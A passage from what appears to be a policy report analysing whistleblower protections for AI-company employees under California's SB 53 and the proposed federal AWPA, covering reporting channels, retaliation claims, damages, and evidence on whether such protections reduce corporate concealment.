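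The monthly updates give the whistleblower a record of how the company handled the danger. If Congress passes the AWPA, it could help her show that the company failed to respond appropriately. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so the company could tell her every month that it is still investigating.

The quarterly reports make concealment riskier for the company, because once the directors have the warning in writing, people the model later injures will find it easier to prove what the company knew. But if the engineer reports the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors may not hear about it for three months, and the company may have released the model by then.

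The exception for accused executives frees the company from its duty to show them the report but does not forbid the company from doing so. If the engineer accuses the chief executive of ordering staff to hide the result, the person running the process may well work for the chief executive. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explain what makes a process "reasonable". A company could put its in-house lawyers in charge, whose duty is to the company, not to the person reporting.

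### How many people could have sent the report

A company that receives an anonymous report can try to identify the author by considering who knew enough to write it. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid this. LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the process.

In the earlier example, 20 insiders know about a hazard and five of them are covered employees. If all 20 can use the process, a manager who guesses at random has a 5% chance of identifying the person who reported it. If only the five can use it, the chance is 20%. If the report quotes a test log that only two of them have opened, the chance is 50%, and other clues, such as who complained at the last meeting, could raise it further. Opening the process to everyone therefore protects the covered employees, but only if some colleagues who aren't covered also know about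 the hazard.

An employee may reveal her interest in whistleblowing before she reports anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. AIWI's *AI Companies* also cites at least one former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

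### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that she is reporting a danger or violation of the required kind. To be protected from retaliation, she must also have reasonable cause for that belief.

For example, a researcher hears a rumour at lunch that a model has given a tester instructions for making a nerve agent. She believes it and reports it without opening the test log, which shows that the model refused. She has acted in good faith, so she is entitled to use the reporting process and receive updates. But if the company works out who she is and fires her, it can argue that a rumour she could easily have checked did not give her reasonable cause. She may then have no claim under SB 53.

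The legislature could close this gap by protecting every good-faith report made through the internal process. That would protect some careless reports, but they would do little harm because the information would stay inside the company. A stricter standard makes more sense for reports to the government, where a false alarm may take up a small staff's time.

### What companies promise in their own policies

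SB 53 does not require developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, and by early 2026 four of the six major companies that AIWI tracks had not done so. OpenAI was the first to publish its policy, in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. Its anonymous "Integrity Line" lets the company reply to someone who files a report without learning who they are. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days.

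OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently from allegations of misconduct. An allegation of fraud can lead to a formal investigation, with interviews and a document search. A safety concern goes to the compliance team, which consults experts about whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team can escalate the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the company has already made a legitimate business decision. OpenAI's policy states that this review is not a formal investigation.

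This is a sensible way to handle an honest disagreement about a model, but it works poorly for exposing concealment by the decision-makers. An employee who suspects concealment should probably report it as a violation of law or company policy, if she can, because the policy treats violations as misconduct.

OpenAI's policy is the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). But AIWI found that it did not include an explicit commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or its quarterly reports to officers and directors, and that it described no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice, and the law applies regardless of what the policy omits. AIWI also noted that the policy lets all staff use the anonymous line, which goes further than SB 53 requires.

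Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. An employee who sees a danger outside that framework may have to rely on other internal rules. Google DeepMind has not published its own policy. Its staff can use the reporting channels in Google's code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

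The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the results from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Quality checks | AI safety provisions | Overall |
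|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The three best companies have decent rules for making a report but weak rules for handling it afterwards. No company offered a formal appeal or had an outside body certify its system. OpenAI's 2026 policy has since made some improvements, such as a deadline for acknowledging reports of misconduct and a check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some investigations close.

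The institute gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed. These scores look too generous, because OpenAI's 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and describes protected public disclosure only in an appendix for staff in the European Union.

A good policy also does little if the company punishes critics anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement. This probably refers to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company.

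Few companies have an independent office that could receive a report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer. These companies may have auditors their frameworks don't mention, but an employee cannot tell from the framework whether anyone independent will read her report.

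### Which officials a worker can tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report outside the company to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority". Luskin thinks it is unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's attorney general or the federal one. It much more likely means California's, because the same section lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that California's attorney general runs.

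Whether "a federal authority" includes Congress is less clear. The phrase is broad, and the Act doesn't define it. LawAI and Luskin both doubt that it clearly covers members of Congress. An employer could argue that Sarbanes-Oxley lists Congress separately from federal agencies, which suggests that legislators name Congress when they want to include it. An employee could reply that Congress can investigate companies and compel testimony, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. The employee's argument is reasonable, but reporting to the state attorney general first would be safer.

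If she is reporting a violation of law, California's general whistleblower statute also protects her when she gives information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. She could therefore report a breach of SB 53 to a congressional committee investigating AI companies. If the danger breaks no law, her protection again depends on the meaning of "a federal authority".

The AWPA would remove the doubt about reports to Congress by protecting those made to any member or committee. It would also protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, and the US attorney general. Inside the company, it would protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or address the problem.

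The bill leaves a smaller doubt about whether it protects reports to CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate anyone, so an employer could argue that it is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. SB 53's looser wording covers it more easily. Congress could remove the doubt by naming CAISI in the bill. This would be useful because CAISI's staff are more likely than most officials to understand a technical report.

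### What the agencies can do with a report

The table summarises the position of the three government bodies most likely to receive a report about an AI hazard.

| Recipient | What it can receive | What it can investigate or compel | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Covered employees' reports of catastrophic risk; any employee's report of a violation of law | Can subpoena records and sue over violations; has no clear mandate over lawful dangers | Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests |
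| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from developers and the public; large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | Must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's; has no clear power to make a company change course | Both kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests; only staff who need the summaries may see them |
| CAISI | Whatever people choose to send; no whistleblower channel set up by statute | Tests models, mainly by agreement with developers; cannot order a company to hand over records or delay a release | Federal law restricts the release of trade secrets; no AI-specific rule protects a reporter's identity |

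The attorney general has the most power when the company has broken the law. If the developer left the chemical-plant result out of its published summary, the attorney general can demand the test records and sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer published a full summary and then released the model, there may be no violation to pursue. The attorney general can still pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. But LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so the report may go to someone with no more power to act.

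LawAI also says that these external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. This is slightly too pessimistic, because California law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Protection is less consistent after that. According to the text in AGORA, officials who forward a report must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list omits the risk to the employee. But the attorney general's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The first report is due in January and will go to the governor and the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

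The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* guidance describes the submissions as confidential. An employee can use the portal too, but her legal protection depends on what she reports. SB 53 does not list the Office as a recipient for warnings about dangers that break no law. If she reports an incident that her company has concealed, the general whistleblower statute protects her because she is reporting a violation. If the company has already reported the incident properly and she is only adding her own account, she may have no protection.

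State officials also need to understand the reports they receive. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and the respondents may be more worried than their colleagues, but the unanimous result is still discouraging. The attorney general's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and a contributor to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

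Ganz and Koch hope that the Office will use SB 53 to give developers detailed requirements for assessing risks, so that less depends on employees. SB 53 gives the Office little explicit power to do this. The Office sets up the reporting system and can approve equivalent federal standards for incident reports, but each developer writes its own framework and can propose its own schedule for summaries of internal risks.

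Other federal agencies have stronger powers over narrower subjects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading safety claims, and Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could use fraud and computer-crime laws. Both agencies can demand documents. Senators are considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions against harm. Until Congress gives some agency such a power, a federal official who receives a warning about a lawful but dangerous model may be able to do little more than ask the company about it.

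### The press and the public

Like most American whistleblower laws for the private sector, SB 53 and the AWPA do not protect an employee who reports a hazard to a newspaper or posts about it online. The First Amendment doesn't protect that employee either, because it restricts the government, not private employers.

Legislators have reasons to prefer that whistleblowers report to officials. An official can check a report before anyone acts on it, order the company to produce records, and keep trade secrets confidential. A reporter can do only some of this, and a mistaken story may damage an innocent company before it can reply. If the engineer who mistook a replica server for a real hospital's server had gone to the press, thousands of patients might have wrongly believed that an AI model had copied their medical records.

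These reasons assume that the official can and will act. A covered engineer might report the chemical-plant result to the attorney general, wait four months, and then learn that the company has broken no law. The model would still be on sale, and the plant's managers would not know that it can disable their safety systems. A newspaper could warn them the next day. Publicity can also work where the law offers little help, as it did when OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of the first press reports.

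The European Union protects public disclosure when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, a rule OpenAI describes in its policy for European staff. An employee in Dublin can therefore have a protected route to the press that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, even if both saw the same test. AIWI criticised California's expert group for not recommending a right to go public about imminent threats.

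The best argument against such a right is again security. Publishing a software flaw is dangerous until it is fixed, and publishing instructions for making a pathogen may always be dangerous. No court can recall the information afterwards, and the employee may not realise which details would most help an attacker. Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since a warning seldom has to reveal them.

A law could protect a general warning without protecting disclosure of the details. The engineer could say that the model can disable safety systems at chemical plants, that she told the attorney general in March and that the company still sells it. She could not publish the prompts or name the vulnerable equipment. The warning would still carry some risk, because it would tell attackers which model to try. But attackers can already experiment with a released model, and plant owners need to know about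 the danger to prepare for it. Secrecy is easier to justify for an unreleased model, as long as the company keeps the model secure.

The law would also need a waiting period. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar period could apply to AI hazards, except when the danger is imminent. That seems better than protecting every leak or leaving an employee with no safe way to speak once officials have declined to act.

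Employees can already reach the public indirectly through Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in congressional proceedings. This protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971. An employee who gives a member evidence of an AI hazard cannot control how much of it the member makes public, but the AWPA would still protect her for providing it if she acted lawfully.

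### Lawyers and support groups

An employee considering a report should normally speak to her own lawyer first, because the company's lawyers represent the company, even if they are friendly and run the reporting line. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. This advice seems too strong as a general rule, since a manager can often fix an honest mistake faster than any agency. The advice is more persuasive if the employee thinks senior managers already know about the hazard and are hiding it.

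A lawyer can check whether a whistleblower is a covered employee, read her equity agreement and choose a recipient to whom she can report with legal protection. Their conversations are normally privileged, so the company usually cannot obtain them in a lawsuit. The lawyer can also submit a report for her without giving her name. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous claims for rewards only from people who have a lawyer.

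AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free, and offers grants towards their legal defence. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European requirements for staff at AI companies.

Technical advice is harder to obtain safely, because the people best able to judge a hazard may work at organisations that no whistleblower law lists as recipients. An insider who shares information with them risks dismissal, as when OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged disclosures to an outside safety group. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to avoid this risk by letting insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An insider might ask how serious it would be if a model could disable a certain type of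 safety system, without saying that one can. A very specific question could still reveal the secret or identify her, so she should have her lawyer read it before she sends it.

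## Proving retaliation and what a successful claim pays

An employee who sues over retaliation generally has to prove that the law protected her report, that the company knew or suspected she had made it, that the company then harmed her, and that the report helped cause the harm. Even then, the company wins if it proves that it would have treated her the same way if she had reported nothing.

### The report, the company's knowledge and the harm

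Some claims fail because of the employee's report, before a court considers why she lost her job. Paul Lisenby, a former executive at the medical technology company Olympus, sued under a statute that protects employees of federal contractors. He said Olympus had fired him for drawing attention to mismanaged contracts with the Department of Veterans Affairs. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because Lisenby had not alleged an objectively reasonable belief that Olympus had engaged in gross mismanagement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower* (2026). An AI researcher who tells her manager only that a release worries her could lose for a similar reason. An email that names the test, the result and the danger or broken rule would put her in a much stronger position.

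Retaliation is less likely when a report is anonymous, but the company's knowledge of who wrote it is then hardest to prove. Suppose a covered engineer reports anonymously through SB 53's internal process and her manager dismisses her a month later. If he says he had no idea who wrote the report, she needs evidence that he knew or suspected it was her, such as messages in which he guessed at the author.

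A manager may also guess wrong about who made a report and punish a colleague who reported nothing. California's general whistleblower statute covers this case, since an employer's mistaken belief is enough. SB 53's own section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, and the AWPA forbids retaliation for something the person did, so neither clearly protects the colleague.

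Dismissal is usually easy to prove. The AWPA also lists demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment as forms of retaliation. SB 53 simply forbids developers to retaliate, so a court would have to decide whether that includes, for example, cutting off a safety researcher's computing budget. It probably does if she can no longer do her job properly.

### The report as a contributing factor

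In many American employment cases, an employee has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Under SB 53, she has to show only that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her, even if the company had other reasons too.

California's general whistleblower statute has the same test, which the state's supreme court considered in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours, so that a store would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance, and a federal trial court ruled for the company because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The California court held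 that he didn't have to show this. An employee can win even if the company's stated reason was genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the firing.

The AWPA takes its test for retaliation from a federal law that protects airline workers, as does Sarbanes-Oxley. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's clients, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and said it was cutting costs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

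This matters at an AI company because a manager can retaliate without malice. An executive might sincerely think that a researcher who keeps writing to regulators is bad for morale and dismiss her with regret, but that regret is not a defence under *Murray*.

The report must still have played some actual part in the dismissal. In February 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict again, because the trial judge had described a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect" the bank's decision. The court thought a jury could apply those words to a report that might have led to a dismissal but played no part in Murray's.

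### When the company has another reason

Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, SB 53 requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. The company's account must be highly probable, not just more likely than not.

Suppose the evidence shows a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed an engineer anyway for mishandling data. The company would win under the ordinary standard but lose under SB 53. In 100 such cases, SB 53 would make about 60 companies pay for dismissals they would have made anyway. The ordinary standard would instead leave about 40 employees with nothing, although they were dismissed because of their reports.

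The higher standard therefore burdens employers, including some who have done nothing wrong. The main justification is that the company controls most of the evidence. It knows who made the decision and when, and it can keep a record of its reasons. An employee has often lost access to her work email by the time she learns she needs it as evidence.

A company with a good reason can usually meet the standard. If an engineer harasses a colleague and then reports a hazard the day before her disciplinary hearing, the company can produce the earlier harassment complaint, the date of the hearing and the names of others it dismissed for similar behaviour. SB 53 lets the company discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim, even while a court order protects her job.

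Confidentiality breaches are harder to judge because AI companies have broad rules that many employees probably break. If 40 employees shared internal documents carelessly and the company fired only the one who had complained about safety, it would struggle to prove that it would have fired her if she hadn't complained, even though she did break the rule.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal shows how this test could decide a case. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The alleged leak was a document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. But *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts that he said the company told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not also written a memo about security.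 If that is true, the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI could not prove that it would have fired him without it. He would still have had to show that a law protected the memo. The AWPA might have protected it, because it explicitly covers reports of security lapses.

An employee can also receive less if the company discovers misconduct after dismissing her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, a newspaper learned during the lawsuit that a former secretary had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court allowed her claim to continue, but held that an employee in this position should normally not get her job back and should receive back pay only until the day the employer discovers misconduct it would have fired her for. A whistleblower who copies a whole server to protect herself could therefore win her case but lose most of the award.

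### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. The dismissal followed a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and had raised concerns about child safety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI safety VP reportedly fired for sexual discrimination against her male colleague*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised.

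Beiermeister would first have to show that the law protected her objections. Adult content is unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would probably not help her. California's general statute would protect her if she had told a manager that the launch would break the law and had reasonable cause to believe it. She might have said, for example, that it would be illegal because the company's age checks could not keep children out. But OpenAI could argue that a product it had not yet launched could not have broken any law. Under the AWPA, she could have argued that the company was failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health.

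The company's knowledge and the harm would be easier to prove. She was a senior executive, her opposition was apparently no secret, and she lost her job. It is much less certain that she lost it because of her opposition. Sayidali and colleagues observe that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. That timing could matter in California, where state law since 2024 has presumed retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report that the general statute protects, though the employer can rebut the presumption. But a colleague's complaint could easily have arrived in the same weeks by coincidence.

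The most useful evidence would be the dates. If the colleague complained before she objected to adult mode, and the company was already investigating, OpenAI would have a much better defence. If somebody went looking for complaints after she objected, she would have a much better claim. A court would also want to know:

- whether the people who decided to dismiss her had discussed her objections, and in what words;
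- whether the colleague or the investigators had a stake in the launch;
- whether she had a chance to answer the allegation;
- what OpenAI had done about similar allegations against people who had not objected to a product.

The last of these could be decisive. Even if the discrimination happened, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed her for it anyway, which would be difficult if it had only warned other executives for the same conduct.

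Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one could prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. That is probably true of outsiders, but in a lawsuit she could demand the company's messages and question its executives under oath, and she would not need to prove that retaliation was the only reason for her dismissal. No lawsuit by Beiermeister has become public.

### Other disputes at AI companies

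OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni over their handling of confidential information raises similar problems of proof. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI instead described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR.

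That difference would matter to a court, because an employer whose explanation changes is less believable. The court would also want to see what OpenAI had authorised Korbak to share. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. The department's records should show whether she asked, and the email system's logs should show what she opened afterwards. Balesni's case may depend on the documents he shared, since the three say he had removed sensitive details from them.

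Reports to METR are unlikely to have legal protection, so the researchers' best claims would rest on what they told OpenAI's own managers. In their letter, they expressed concern about whether the company would still be able to monitor its advanced models. If they had told a manager before the firings that OpenAI was breaking a commitment in its published safety framework, and reasonably believed it, California law would have protected that report. None of the three is publicly known to have sued.

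Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX in Santa Clara County court in June 2026, as BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports. He says he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was not prioritizing safety in its Grok chatbot, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

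SB 53 was not in force when xAI fired Kim, so he relies on older California law. The planned presentation may help him, because the general statute also forbids firing someone to prevent a report. But he will still have to show that he had reported, or was about to report, something he reasonably believed was illegal.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued it in November 2025. He says the company fired him days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", which included a warning that its robots could fracture a human skull, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. Figure denies the claims and says he performed poorly, according to AllMind's summary. The written complaints and the gap of only days are a promising start for Gruendel's case. Bad performance reviews would help Figure considerably if they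 came before the complaints, but would help Gruendel if they were written only afterwards.

### From the Labor Department to federal court

An employee in California can sue in state court without first going to an agency. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the AWPA, an employee would first have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department had not issued a final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

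The bill's time limits could mislead a whistleblower. She must sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of the day she learned or should have learned the key facts, and never after ten years. The wording, which follows Dodd-Frank's, is clumsy because the ten-year limit has no purpose if the six-year limit is absolute.

The shortest deadline comes from the aviation law whose procedure the bill adopts. That law gives an employee only 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department, and the AWPA sets no other deadline for that complaint. An engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose a claim that she thought she had years to bring.

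The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would investigate first. If it found reasonable cause to believe her, it could order the company to take her back while the case continued, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such early orders. Either side could then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If OSHA rejected her complaint and she did not object within 30 days, the rejection would become final and she could no longer go to federal court.

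Few employees win at OSHA, where findings for the employee have typically made up only a few per cent of published outcomes over the past decade. Around a fifth of outcomes are settlements, and some of those employees probably had good claims. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general found that investigations took about nine months on average to close, so many employees could have gone to court before theirs finished. Court may take far longer. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and thirteen years later an appeals court ordered a new trial.

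The bill also applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat them for cases in federal court. A company could argue that an employee in court must therefore meet the ordinary, stricter test. A judge might well reject that argument, since it would be odd for a claim to become harder to prove because the department was slow. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

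### Compulsory arbitration

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The AWPA would make that requirement unenforceable for claims brought under the act. SB 53 has no similar rule, and California could not easily add one, because federal law generally prevents states from banning arbitration agreements. A covered employee who signed such an agreement may therefore have to argue her SB 53 claim in private.

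Arbitration is usually quicker than a lawsuit and sometimes cheaper, but there is no jury and hardly any right of appeal. It also keeps evidence out of public view, which matters more in a whistleblower case than in a dispute over a bonus. To prove that her report was reasonable, a whistleblower may have to produce the test results that the company concealed. In open court, other people might learn of the hazard from the case, although a judge can seal documents that would help an attacker.

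### What an engineer could recover

Suppose an engineer earns $350,000 a year and has $1.2 million in unvested equity, a quarter of which vests each year. Her company dismisses her for reporting a hazard. She spends two years looking for work and then takes a job that pays $250,000 with no equity. Three years after the dismissal, she wins in court. By then she has lost $800,000 in salary and $900,000 in equity, and she will lose the last $300,000 of equity in the fourth year. The total is $2 million, the same loss as in the earlier model of the employee's decision. Her lawyers have also charged $400,000.

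California's civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.5% of her loss. LawAI points out that this would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The penalty is in the general whistleblower statute, not SB 53's own section, so it may not apply if she reported a danger that broke no law.

A lawsuit would matter much more. SB 53's whistleblower section authorises injunctions and legal fees but does not list damages. LawAI still expects a successful whistleblower to receive them. A dismissed whistleblower can usually also claim that her dismissal violated public policy, which can bring punitive damages. The table excludes punitive damages, interest and any award for distress.

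| Loss | Amount | California lawsuit | AWPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary before judgment | $800,000 | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
| Equity due to vest before judgment | $900,000 | Probably $900,000 | $1.8 million if it counts as back pay; otherwise probably $900,000 |
| Equity due to vest later | $300,000 | $300,000 if the court awards future losses | Vests on schedule if she gets her job back |
| Legal fees | $400,000 | $400,000 if the court chooses to award them | $400,000 |

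Under the AWPA, she would receive between $3.2 million and $4.1 million, because the act doubles back pay and requires the company to cover her legal fees. With an even chance of winning, she could expect to recover $1.4 million to $1.85 million, excluding the fees, compared with $1 million if a court only compensated her for her losses. Even $4.1 million is less than a tenth of the $50 million the company saved through concealment in the earlier example.

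Reinstatement, the bill's other main remedy, may be worth less than it appears. After three years of litigation, the whistleblower's team may no longer exist, and few people would want to work for managers they had sued. When a return is unrealistic, courts often award future pay instead, and the AWPA's clause allowing "any other appropriate remedy" should permit that.

SB 53's injunction could be worth more to her than any of these awards, if she gets one quickly. Before she has proved her whole case, a judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If a judge ordered the company to take her back after two months, she would have lost about $58,000 in salary and $50,000 in equity, and the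 rest of her equity would continue to vest.

Companies can reasonably object that they may have to keep an employee they no longer trust in a sensitive job for years, on fairly weak evidence. A judge could reduce that problem by ordering the company to keep paying her without restoring her access to secret systems. This would protect her income but would not let her see whether the company had fixed the hazard.

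### Whether lost equity is back pay

In the example, $900,000 depends on whether equity counts as back pay, a term the AWPA does not define. The engineer has a good argument that equity counts. AI companies offer it in place of some salary, and courts in other employment cases have often included lost bonuses and stock options in back pay. If only salary counted, a company could shrink the doubled part of any future award by giving its staff more of their pay in shares.

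The company could answer that back pay means wages already earned, and that nobody earns equity until it vests. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court accepted that restricted stock was a form of wages, but held that a stockbroker who resigned before his shares vested had not earned them. The engineer's position is better than his because she did not choose to leave, and her shares would have vested if the company had obeyed the law.

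Even if she wins that argument, the court has to value the shares. If they tripled in value over the three years, the $900,000 of lost equity would be worth $2.7 million at the time of judgment, or $5.4 million if the court doubled it. If the company was not yet publicly traded, both sides would need experts to argue about the price. Congress could avoid much of this by stating that back pay includes equity that would have vested, valued at the date of judgment.

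A California court may have to consider the question sooner. Kim is asking for the equity he forfeited when xAI fired him, according to LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*.

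## Evidence on whether protections and rewards reduce concealment

Nobody can count the hazards that companies successfully hide, so researchers study concealment indirectly. They examine cases that came to light, compare states whose laws changed at different times, or recreate the problem in a laboratory. Most of this research concerns financial fraud, but the work most relevant to AI concerns workplace injuries.

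### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Someone other than the company itself exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed about 17% of these, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

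Employees may have exposed a larger share of the frauds than the data show, because some journalists and investors probably had secret tips from staff. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds and those that fear of exposure prevented, so it can't show how much whistleblowing deters fraud.

More than a third of the employees hid their identity. Of the 17 who did not, 14 said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

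Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections helped. After the Act passed in 2002, the employees' share of cases fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence against protection. The data end in 2004, and the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them came forward.

Money seemed to matter more. In healthcare, where fraud is often committed against the government and whistleblowers can therefore earn a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was, but the percentages imply that the comparison rests on only about 20 healthcare cases.

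### Companies after an allegation

Whistleblower allegations seem to change how companies behave. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies that had faced allegations with similar companies that had not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the companies that had faced allegations, and the effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

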